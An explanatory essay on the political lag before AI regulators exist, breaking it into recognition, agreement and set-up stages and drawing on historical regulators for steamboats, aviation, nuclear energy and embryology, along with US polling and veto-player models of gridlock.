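# Why new AI regulators take years to create, and how the delay shapes AI governance

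## What has to happen before an AI regulator exists?

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules on artificial intelligence. Panels that only give advice and institutes that only test systems are not regulators by this definition. Governments have created regulators for medicines, aviation, nuclear power and many other technologies, usually some years after the technology came into use. The delay matters more than usual for AI because the systems can change a great deal while politicians negotiate.

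The political lag is the time between the appearance of a technology or capability and the point when a public body can enforce rules on it. Its first part, the recognition lag, lasts until a government formally acknowledges the capability. The agreement lag runs from that acknowledgement to an enacted law or founding decision, and the set-up lag runs from there until a staffed body enforces rules. Suppose a capability appears in January 2027, a government acknowledges it in a policy paper a year later, parliament passes a law in January 2031, and the new body opens its first case in July 2032. The recognition lag is one year, the agreement lag three years and the set-up lag one and a half, so the political lag is five and a half years.

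Economists have long divided policy delays in a similar way. Milton Friedman (1948), in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, separated the time before anyone recognises a need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. The political lag doesn't include this last stage, because it ends when enforcement starts and any change in how companies behave comes later. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the lag for robots that run on general AI models into the delay until effects become visible, the delay until institutions respond, and the delay until support reaches the people who lose out. Liu counts a new enforceable obligation or a formal regulatory review as a response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. This strict definition is useful because governments make many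 statements about AI, and a statement can end only the recognition lag.

### From a capability to a first enforcement case

A developer can create a new AI capability without anyone else acting, and for a while only the developer may know about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders mostly date a capability from its release, so they probably underestimate recognition lags.

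Next, a minister, an agency or a parliamentary committee has to acknowledge on record, for instance in a hearing or a strategy paper, that the capability exists and matters. This step is politically easy because nobody has to agree on a remedy yet. The main cause of delay is ignorance. Developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal test results, and tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues add that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

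The problem then has to reach the agenda, the short list of matters on which a legislature will spend time. Party leaders and committee chairs control that list and can take up only a small share of what is waiting. They respond to headlines as well as importance, so an issue can stall here even if nobody openly opposes it. Proposals are plentiful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, reports that hundreds of measures against specific technological threats are proposed in the US each year at the federal level alone.

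A coalition has to form behind one of those proposals, which brings out disagreements. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, starts with how to define the industry. If the law covers every company that develops an AI system for internal use, then Walmart is an AI company. Many other firms only deploy systems they have bought. Drafters could draw the boundary by the computing power used in training, by category of risk, by commercial sale, or by a firm's place in the supply chain. Each boundary covers different companies and so creates different opponents. A new agency may also take over work from existing ones, which have reasons to resist. Some critics object to the whole effort. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

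A law creating a regulator needs the agreement of every veto player, meaning any person or body that can block a change in the law. An ordinary US bill needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the president's veto. A prime minister with a solid single-party majority faces fewer veto players, though governing in coalition adds more. Supporters of a regulator must win over all of them in the same period, while an opponent can stop the law by persuading just one.

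After the law creating a regulator passes, the legislature has to fund it, the government has to appoint a head, and the head has to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Charging companies fees could spare a new AI regulator some annual budget fights, but it would make the regulator less independent. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from applicant companies pay for 65 per cent of the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA negotiates with those companies over how it will use the fees.

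The staff then write the rules, because statutes tend to set broad duties and leave technical detail to the agency. A US agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and defend the final version in court. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), a concept paper from Georgetown University, argues that existing mechanisms of this kind fall short in both substance and procedure. The courts have also become a bigger obstacle. In 2022 the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, it ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

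The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that the founding statute expressly empower a new agency to interpret ambiguities. This seems like sound legal advice, but vague bills are easier to pass, and opponents fight hardest against clauses like an explicit grant of power. Any time saved in setting up the agency may be lost in getting the bill passed.

Enforcement starts when the regulator opens a case, which requires the power to demand documents and testimony and to impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The AI Now Institute observes that penalties from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, are little more than a routine expense for the biggest technology firms. The FDA has more leverage over its industry because no company can market a new drug without its approval. A regulator with neither large penalties nor control over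 market entry would end the political lag by definition, but might do little to reduce it in practice.

### Five kinds of public body

How much of this sequence a government has to complete depends on what it wants to create.

| Body | Who has to agree | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | A minister or agency head | Give advice that officials are free to ignore |
| Testing institute | The government, which must also find a budget and specialist staff | Examine AI models, often only with the developer's consent |
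| Office inside a ministry | The minister or head of government; also the legislature if the office needs new powers | Coordinate policy, and enforce rules where a law gives it that power |
| Independent regulator | The legislature and every other veto player | Make binding rules, investigate and penalise |
| Legislative oversight committee | The members of the legislature, or of one chamber | Hold hearings, demand evidence and put pressure on ministries and regulators |

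A minister can appoint an advisory panel in weeks, and US law already gives agencies a general procedure for creating one. A testing institute takes longer, mostly because staff and equipment are hard to get. Neither requires a new agreement between political parties. A legislative oversight committee needs votes, but legislators can often create one under their own rules without the executive's consent. It supervises the government and cannot set binding rules for companies by itself.

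Independent regulators are especially slow to create. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the American version to bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission (1887) and the FTC (1914), which combined technical expertise with insulation from politics. That insulation is probably a large part of the reason for the delay. Legislators will not be able to instruct the regulators once they have given them power, so they bargain beforehand over appointments, terms of office and budgets.

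These differences make it easy to misjudge how close a government is to having an AI regulator. A government with a panel, an institute and a policy office is still in the agreement lag if none of them can compel a company to do anything, though the expertise they gather may well shorten the set-up lag later.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Discussions of late regulation lean on two older ideas, and people often run them together.

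Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book-length collection, gathers evidence that science and technology have been accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts have been slowing down. Marchant later applied the idea to AI in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), which describes the problem as technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. His example was nanotechnology, which still had no US law of its own some 15 years after experts began to argue over one.

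The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies two conditions behind the dilemma. Somebody must know that the technology does or will do harm, and it must be possible to change the technology to avoid the harm. Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see both, too much else depended on the car.

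Collingridge recommends keeping technology under control through "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much corrigibility is worth paying for. Croy also points out that many technologies are between complete ignorance and complete entrenchment, where partial predictions are possible. Both objections have force, and the second makes the dilemma a matter of degree. Most people who cite the dilemma skip Collingridge's recommendation, and Genus and Stirling complain that the work is cited more often than it is examined in depth.

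Carvão and colleagues rightly treat the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as separate difficulties that compound each other. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post, makes the common mistake of calling the dilemma in a sense just a restatement of the pacing problem. The pacing problem concerns speed, while the dilemma concerns knowledge and control and would hold even for a technology that changed slowly over decades. A parliament that could foresee every effect of a technology would still have a pacing problem if each law took six years and the technology turned over in two. Faster lawmaking helps with pace, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma if parliament still legislates before it understands the technology's effects.

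The record of regulation is better than the starkest version of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lagged and then caught up, especially where the risk worked through familiar physical mechanisms such as exhaust fumes. Its outlook is less hopeful for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI. The article also divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A society can therefore know enough about a risk and still be unable to act because no body with the authority and staff exists yet.

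### Slow rules and missing institutions

An outdated rule and a missing regulator can look the same from outside, because in both cases a company does something new and no rule fits, but they need very different fixes. An existing regulator can rewrite its own rules using powers it already has. That may be tedious and may end in court, but it doesn't require a new coalition or a vote in the legislature. If there is no regulator, the whole process of creating one has to start from the beginning.

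Existing agencies already have authority over much AI activity. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 500 federal rules, standards and governance documents that bear on AI. The FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices, and the FTC applies its powers over unfair and deceptive practices to AI products. In June 2026, according to *The AI Republic* (2026), an essay from the US law firm Foley & Lardner, the federal government used export controls to issue an order to one of the country's leading AI companies, without needing a new statute. Liu argues more generally that governance lag does not imply an absence of regulation.

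A regulator can update its rules only as far as its founding law allows, and legislators often write for the technology or science of the day. Marchant and colleagues recount that the US Congress once tied clean-air obligations to a particular ozone standard in the same statute that told the regulator to revise the standard periodically. Their volume also reports the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's doubts about leaving agencies to modernise old statutes, since agencies have only a partial view, risk capture and tend to favour the status quo. Some activities also don't clearly fall under any existing regulator. The AI Now Institute finds that AI faces only haphazard checkpoints on the way to the US market, with nothing across the sector comparable to drug approval. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the problem looks more like the lack of an institution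 than the slowness of an existing one.

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule that fitted the systems when it was drafted, such as a threshold based on training compute, may therefore fit them badly later. Bengio and colleagues, who describe this mismatch, connect it to what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk adopting ineffective or even harmful measures if they act on limited evidence, and risk leaving society exposed if they wait for stronger evidence. The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but the speed of AI development makes it worse, because evidence about new risks emerges slowly, and by the time it arrives the most capable systems may no longer be the ones that researchers studied.

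## How long did earlier technologies wait for a regulator?

Most technologies that eventually got a regulator waited decades for it. The table lists eight cases, seven from the United States and one from Britain. The third column gives an earlier official step, such as a weak law or a voluntary body, and the fourth gives the regulator or law that people usually cite. The numbers in brackets are calendar years since an invention or an early public use.

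| Technology | Start | Earlier step | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807, Fulton's boat runs on the Hudson | 1838, first Steamboat Act (31) | 1852, Board of Supervising Inspectors (45) |
| Railways | 1830, Baltimore and Ohio carries passengers | 1874, Senate committee report (44) | 1887, Interstate Commerce Commission (57) |
| Telephone | 1876, Bell's patent | 1910, Interstate Commerce Commission gains authority (34) | 1934, Federal Communications Commission (58) |
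| Radio broadcasting | 1920, regular broadcasts begin | 1927, Federal Radio Commission (7) | 1934, Federal Communications Commission (14) |
| Aviation | 1903, first powered flight | 1926, Air Commerce Act (23) | 1958, Federal Aviation Agency (55) |
| Cars | 1908, Ford's Model T | 1924, Commerce Department safety conference (16) | 1966, federal vehicle safety law (58) |
| Nuclear energy | 1938, discovery of fission | 1946, Atomic Energy Commission (8) | 1975, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (37) |
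| Human embryology (Britain) | 1978, first birth after in vitro fertilisation (IVF) | 1985, Voluntary Licensing Authority (7) | 1991, Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (13) |

The median wait is 50 years for the regulator and about 20 for the earlier step. Neither number is very useful as a forecast, partly because the rows measure different things. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, began by regulating railway rates and business practices. According to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024), railways first received subsidies, then came under economic regulation, and became subject to a major federal safety law only in 1893. The Federal Communications Commission mostly combined powers over telephones and radio that other bodies already held. States had been registering cars and licensing drivers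 for decades before Congress regulated vehicle design in 1966.

### Steamboats: fourteen years under a law that failed

In 1824 a boiler burst on the steamboat *Aetna* in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered a bill but didn't pass it because of the press of other business, according to Mashaw's (2008) history of American administration before the Civil War. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 more people. A House committee then drafted inspection rules, but it doubted in its report that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a steamboat. That bill also failed, as did President Jackson's request for a law in 1833.

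The historian John Burke attributed the delay largely to doubts about whether the federal government could interfere with private business. Mashaw finds Burke's evidence thin, since constitutional objections hardly appear in the debates on the laws that did pass. Ignorance about why boilers exploded is probably a better explanation. A popular theory held that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, suggest that federal research of this kind may have done more for safety than federal regulation.

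The Senate had already passed a steamboat safety bill when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The House then acted, and the new law gave steamboat owners until 1 October to take out new licences. Federal judges appointed part-time inspectors, who had no standards to apply and earned five dollars from the owner for each boiler they passed. Owners could shop along the river for a lenient inspector. The law also threatened negligent crews with manslaughter charges, but juries wouldn't convict, and prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first ten years. The law created no agency, so the political lag didn't end in 1838.

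Congress did not replace this system until August 1852. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI, stresses that the second Act passed only thirty-three days after the loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. The *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the preceding eight months. But Mashaw notes that a Senate committee had recommended many of the law's technical provisions in 1840, twelve years before the disasters that may have supplied the votes to pass it.

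The set-up lag after Congress passed the Act was only about half a year. The Act created a board of nine supervising inspectors to make rules and oversee the licensing of vessels, pilots and engineers. Several came from the steamboat trade, and one had been indicted for manslaughter, and acquitted, after fifteen passengers drowned in a racing accident. The board first met on 27 October 1852 and adopted rules for pilots within a week. By March 1853 a local board in Cincinnati had suspended the licences of pilots who failed to sound bells and whistles often enough in fog.

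Langlois and colleagues used estimates of boiler explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers to test the two laws. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. The rate in 1853 was 0.0022, compared with the 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend. The rate had already roughly halved between the early 1830s and about 1850 as boilers and working practices improved, and the comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes in the early 1850s. Even so, it suggests that a better law in 1838 could have saved lives over the next fourteen years.

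Scholars disagree about when this wait ended. Mashaw considers the 1852 board an early regulatory agency in almost every respect. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats enforcement as fragmented until an 1871 Act created a centralised service. That Act came six years after an explosion on the overloaded *Sultana* killed an estimated 1,700 people. The wait was 45 years if it ended in 1852, or 64 years if it ended in 1871.

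### Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

American aviation companies wanted federal regulation because flying was dangerous, liability insurance was unavailable, and the public didn't trust the aircraft. The *Brief History* published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US aviation regulator, records that industry leaders thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. In 1919 President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress did not act, according to *FAA History*, an air traffic control history site. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *S. 2815, a Bill to Create a Bureau of Civil Aviation* (1921) did not become law either.

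The Air Commerce Act took seven years even though the industry had requested it. U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission material identifies two groups of opponents, people who distrusted government interference and people who wanted to leave regulation to the states. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, adds that manufacturers were suspicious of one another and that the lobby for the law often couldn't agree on what to ask for. Scandal over aircraft spending in the First World War had made politicians wary of aviation. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, mishandled the drafting of one bill and alienated congressmen he needed. Existing congressional committees each covered part of aviation and wouldn't give it up to a new committee.

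Two events in 1925 ended the deadlock. The Kelly Act let private companies carry airmail under contract, which brought large investors into the industry. Then General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect after an airship crashed. His allies in Congress were pushing for a single department to run all aviation, civil and military. President Coolidge disliked that idea and feared its cost, so he appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, a college friend. The board recommended a modest civil aviation bureau inside the Commerce Department, and Coolidge told congressional leaders he wanted legislation to go no further.

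The Senate bill was short and covered only interstate and international flights. The House version also covered flights within states, which alarmed defenders of states' rights. Negotiators agreed on federal licensing for interstate and international flying and federal traffic rules for everyone using the airways. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, about eight months after he appointed the board. Downs gives Coolidge much of the credit, and the chronology supports this, though the president acted mainly to prevent a law he disliked more.

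According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the new Aeronautics Branch inspected its first aircraft on 7 December 1926 and issued regulations on 31 December. Pilots and aircraft owners had until May 1927 to apply for licences or face a 500-dollar fine. MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped write the Act, ran the branch.

Industry support did not remove the need for a coalition, though it may have a stronger effect where companies face many conflicting state rules. The American Historical Association observes that transport companies often stop opposing federal regulation in order to get preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, because one regulator is easier to deal with than 51. Aviation companies had less of that incentive in the early 1920s because few states had yet regulated flying.

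### When does the clock start and stop?

Aviation shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of dates. The start could be the first flight in 1903; the first serious harm, in September 1908, when a crash killed Orville Wright's passenger Thomas Selfridge; or commercial use, which grew quickly after the airmail law of 1925. The end could be the 1926 Act, the independent Civil Aeronautics Authority of 1938, or the Federal Aviation Agency of 1958.

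| Start | Years to the 1926 Act | Years to the 1938 authority | Years to the 1958 agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight, 1903 | 23 | 35 | 55 |
| First passenger death, 1908 | 18 | 30 | 50 |
| Commercial airmail law, 1925 | 1 | 13 | 33 |

Aviation's wait for a regulator can be counted as 55 years or as one, depending on the start and end points chosen, so the same case can be used to argue that governments are slow or that they are fast. If the count starts at mass use, and mass use means the 1930s, when the big domestic airlines were established, the lag is negative because regulation came first.

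For the political lag, 1927 is a better date than 1958, because federal officials had been licensing pilots and enforcing safety rules for three decades by the time of the 1958 Act. The later date is popular because the present agency descends from that Act, which was an important reform. A collision over the Grand Canyon in June 1956 killed all 128 people on two airliners. In May 1957 a presidential adviser recommended an independent agency by 1959, but *Air Law*, a contemporary law review note, credits later crashes, especially two in 1958, with moving Congress. The approach of jet airliners added pressure, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. A senator introduced the bill on 21 May 1958, and the president signed it on 23 August.

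By that count, the lag from the first flight was about 24 years. If Wilson's 1919 proposal marks recognition, the recognition lag was 16 years, the agreement lag seven and the set-up lag about one. The 1919 date is debatable, because the government knew about aircraft by 1909, when the US Army bought one, but it did not acknowledge civil flying as something to regulate until 1919.

Choosing a start date is even harder for AI. The workshop that gave the field its name took place in 1956, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so measuring from one instead of the other changes any lag by 66 years. It makes more sense to measure from when a particular capability appeared, and to say which one.

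### Nuclear energy: a state monopoly and the Joint Committee

The United States had a civilian nuclear agency within seventeen months of the bombing of Hiroshima. It could move this quickly because there was no private industry to regulate. The government had developed the technology in secret during the war and owned the materials, the plants and most of the knowledge.

The dispute was therefore about who in government would be in charge. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run the programme. Scientists who had worked on the bomb organised against it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put five civilian commissioners in control. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947, inheriting wartime laboratories and staff.

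Congress was giving this commission enormous powers, and most of its work would be secret. The same Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts, and Congress had to send it every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. Unlike most joint committees, which only study and report, it could send legislation to both chambers, so nuclear bills avoided the disputes between committees that had stalled aviation legislation.

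It probably also made the original delegation easier to accept, since legislators could always monitor an agency that outsiders couldn't inspect. But it left both oversight of the commission and the writing of its laws to a small group of members who became enthusiasts for nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

A separate safety regulator took much longer. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the commission both to promote the industry and to license it. Critics saw the conflict of interest early on. The commission separated some of its regulatory staff from the rest, but the same commissioners still oversaw both functions. Congress split them only in 1974, after licence applications had surged, environmental groups had won in court and the oil crisis had prompted a reorganisation of energy research.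 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, three months after the law passed, mostly with staff from the old agency. No American reactor disaster forced the change; the accident at Three Mile Island came four years later.

Nuclear energy had a regulator almost at once, if we count an agency whose job also included helping private reactor owners succeed. Those owners operated under that agency for two decades.

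### Embryology: an inquiry builds agreement

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. No disaster followed, but people worried about the status of the embryo, and Parliament was deeply divided over whether scientists should experiment on human embryos at all.

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from medicine, law, theology and social work. Two years later it recommended a statutory licensing authority for clinics and research. It also proposed that no embryo be kept alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation, shortly before the first trace of the future spine appears. The members still disagreed on the morality, and three opposed embryo research altogether. But an inspector can check a limit set in days, and a legislator can defend it to constituents, whatever their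 view of when life begins.

Agreement in Parliament still took six more years. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would in effect have banned embryo research, and it failed only because opponents used up the time. The government was in no hurry to force a vote on the subject, so it issued a consultation in 1986 and a policy paper in 1987. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which visited clinics and applied the 14-day limit. Researchers campaigned too, stressing that their work might prevent inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons backed research by 364 votes to 193, with members free to vote as they wished.

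The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the regulator began licensing in August 1991. The recognition lag was about four years, the agreement lag eight and the set-up lag nine months. Warnock's inquiry deserves credit for a design that survived the process almost intact. The near success of Powell's bill also helped, because it gave scientists good reason to prefer a regulator to a ban, and the voluntary authority gave MPs a working example before they voted.

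### Asilomar: quick rules without a new regulator

Rules for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came much faster. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the call for a pause.

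The conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. No products were on sale, and there were hardly any companies; Genentech, the industry's pioneer, was founded only in 1976. The scientists could also take practical precautions, such as working in sealed laboratories and using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The organisers kept the agenda narrow, mostly leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

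The guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. In 1986 the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing agencies. Asilomar is a good precedent for making rules quickly among researchers who share a funder, but a weak one for a privately funded industry.

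### Technologies missing from the list

Recombinant DNA has no row in the table because it never got its own American regulator. Lists like this include only technologies that eventually got one, which can make the typical wait look too short. Suppose ten technologies appear in the same year. Five get a regulator after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five still have none after 60. The first five waited 30 years on average, but the other five have already waited twice that long. Statisticians handle this by recording each unfinished wait as "60 years so far" instead of leaving it out. A count like this would include nanotechnology, Marchant's example of the pacing problem.

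Which technologies count as having a regulator also depends on the country, so IVF would appear on a British list but not an American one. Britain had a regulator for IVF clinics thirteen years after the first IVF birth. The United States created no equivalent, and a 1992 federal law mainly required clinics to report their success rates.

The lack of a dedicated regulator is sometimes harmless. American insurers and engineers agreed on a national code for electrical wiring in 1897, and states and cities later wrote it into law, so there was less need for a national wiring regulator. Other technologies, such as jet airliners, came under existing regulators immediately, and nobody records them as cases with a lag of zero. Leaving them out makes governments look slower than they are. There is also an opposite error, from leaving out technologies that are still waiting for a regulator, and nobody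 can work out which effect is larger without a complete list of technologies, which doesn't exist.

### Predictions for AI

Nobody can predict from these cases how many years an AI regulator will take to create. There are only eight of them, mostly from one country, and historians chose the dates with hindsight. The federal government of the 1830s had almost no experience of regulating an industry, whereas a legislature today can copy a dozen existing agencies. Drug and consumer-finance regulation would add cases, but those would have some of the same problems.

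These earlier cases give some reason to expect that most of the wait for an AI regulator will come before the law passes. In all four cases described at length, a body was at work within about nine months of the decisive Act. Each had a head start, such as inspectors from the steamboat trade, wartime nuclear staff or a voluntary authority that had already visited the clinics. A government that passes an AI law without a similar head start should expect to take longer to set up its regulator.

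A first law may also provide less oversight than it appears to. The 1838 Act gave steamboat passengers only nominal protection for fourteen years, and the nuclear industry's regulator also promoted the industry. An AI statute with vague standards and inspectors chosen by the companies would resemble the 1838 Act, so measurements of the lag should not end on the date the first law is signed.

Aviation is the most useful political comparison when AI companies say they want rules, as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did before the Senate in May 2023. Aviation companies asked for rules for years without success until a president had his own reasons to act. Nuclear energy is a poor guide to speed, because the state owned that technology and private companies own the leading AI models. Embryology is more encouraging, since it shows that a divided parliament can create a regulator without a catastrophe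 to prompt it. But the 14-day limit still suited the science when it became law, six years after Warnock proposed it, while a limit on AI training compute might be outdated sooner.

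## Why is agreement slow even when most people want regulation?

The United States still has no federal AI regulator, although nine in ten Americans think it is important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the September survey reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent called guardrails very important and 17 per cent somewhat important. Most voters also think Congress and the Trump administration take the risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

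Agreement is slow partly because people can support "guardrails" without agreeing on what the word means. One person may have in mind a licensing agency and another a ban on chatbots for children. Both can answer yes, but their answers don't show whether they want a new public body. Vagueness can't explain all of the delay, though, because on a more specific question in the same survey, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

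### Support and salience

Support is the share of people who favour a policy, and salience is how much the issue influences their votes. Politicians can safely ignore a widely supported policy if few people will vote against them for doing so.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, many more voters supported regulating AI than considered AI one of the most important issues for their vote. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 35 per cent named AI as one of those issues, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 69 per cent for health care and 64 per cent for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about eight in ten said this of lowering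 the cost of living (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

Those numbers are fairly high for an issue that hardly featured in the 2022 midterms. But they probably overstate how much AI matters to voters, because people could name as many issues as they liked. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters considered the economy the single most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

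Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too quickly. A party that spent months of legislative time on an AI regulator couldn't be confident that voters would give it credit.

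Data centres are the best evidence that AI can decide votes. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found that 61 per cent of registered voters dislike officials who support building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent like such officials. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, CBS News's exit poll (2026) found that people who opposed local data centres voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate seat. But Kiley and colleagues found this dislike much more common among Democratic voters (75 per cent) than Republican ones (44 per cent), so many of these people would have voted for Brown anyway, and the poll doesn't show that data centres won him the election. A county board can also refuse a building permit without help from Congress, so anger about data centres may do little to help create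 a federal regulator.

Lawmakers often ignore majority opinion, especially on issues with low salience. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies. The law matched the majority view only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. Members of Congress can also respond to broad but shallow support with a step that takes little effort. In December three House members launched a caucus on AI safety, an informal group that needs nobody else's consent to form and has no power over companies or bills.

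If AI keeps becoming more salient, low salience will explain less of the delay. The remaining explanations concern how politicians and interest groups act once they are paying attention.

### Veto players and the gridlock interval

George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy is harder to change when more actors can veto the change, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of each collective actor, such as a party, are more united. But if two parties must agree and a third sits between them politically, giving the third a veto changes nothing, because it will accept any deal that satisfies the other two. In an earlier study of Western European labour laws in the 1980s, Tsebelis found that coalitions of ideologically distant parties produced fewer significant laws.

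Keith Krehbiel (1998), in *Pivotal Politics*, applied similar reasoning to the United States. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel argued that the outcome depends on the few legislators whose votes complete these large majorities.

Suppose we place AI policies on a line from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, meaning that every frontier model needs a licence. We rank the senators from the least to the most favourable to regulation, and everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their own position. The president is at 10 and will veto almost any new rule. An override needs 67 senators, so the bill has to win over the 34th senator, who is at 30. The median senator, at 50, proposes the bills. (The House works the same way here, so we can leave it out.)

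| Status quo | What the 34th senator accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything up to 60 | The median senator gets a law at 50 |
| 20 | Anything up to 40 | A bill at 50 fails, and a weaker one at 40 passes |
| 35 | Nothing above 35 | Every bill for stronger rules fails |

In the last row, if the 41st senator is at 38, at least 60 senators want stronger rules but still can't get them. Weakening the rules is also hard, because a bill to do so needs 60 votes and must satisfy the 60th senator, whom we can put at 62. Any status quo between 30 and 62 therefore survives, a range Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval.

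Public opinion has little direct effect in this model. In April 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A Senate amendment to extend the checks won 54 votes but failed because it needed 60.

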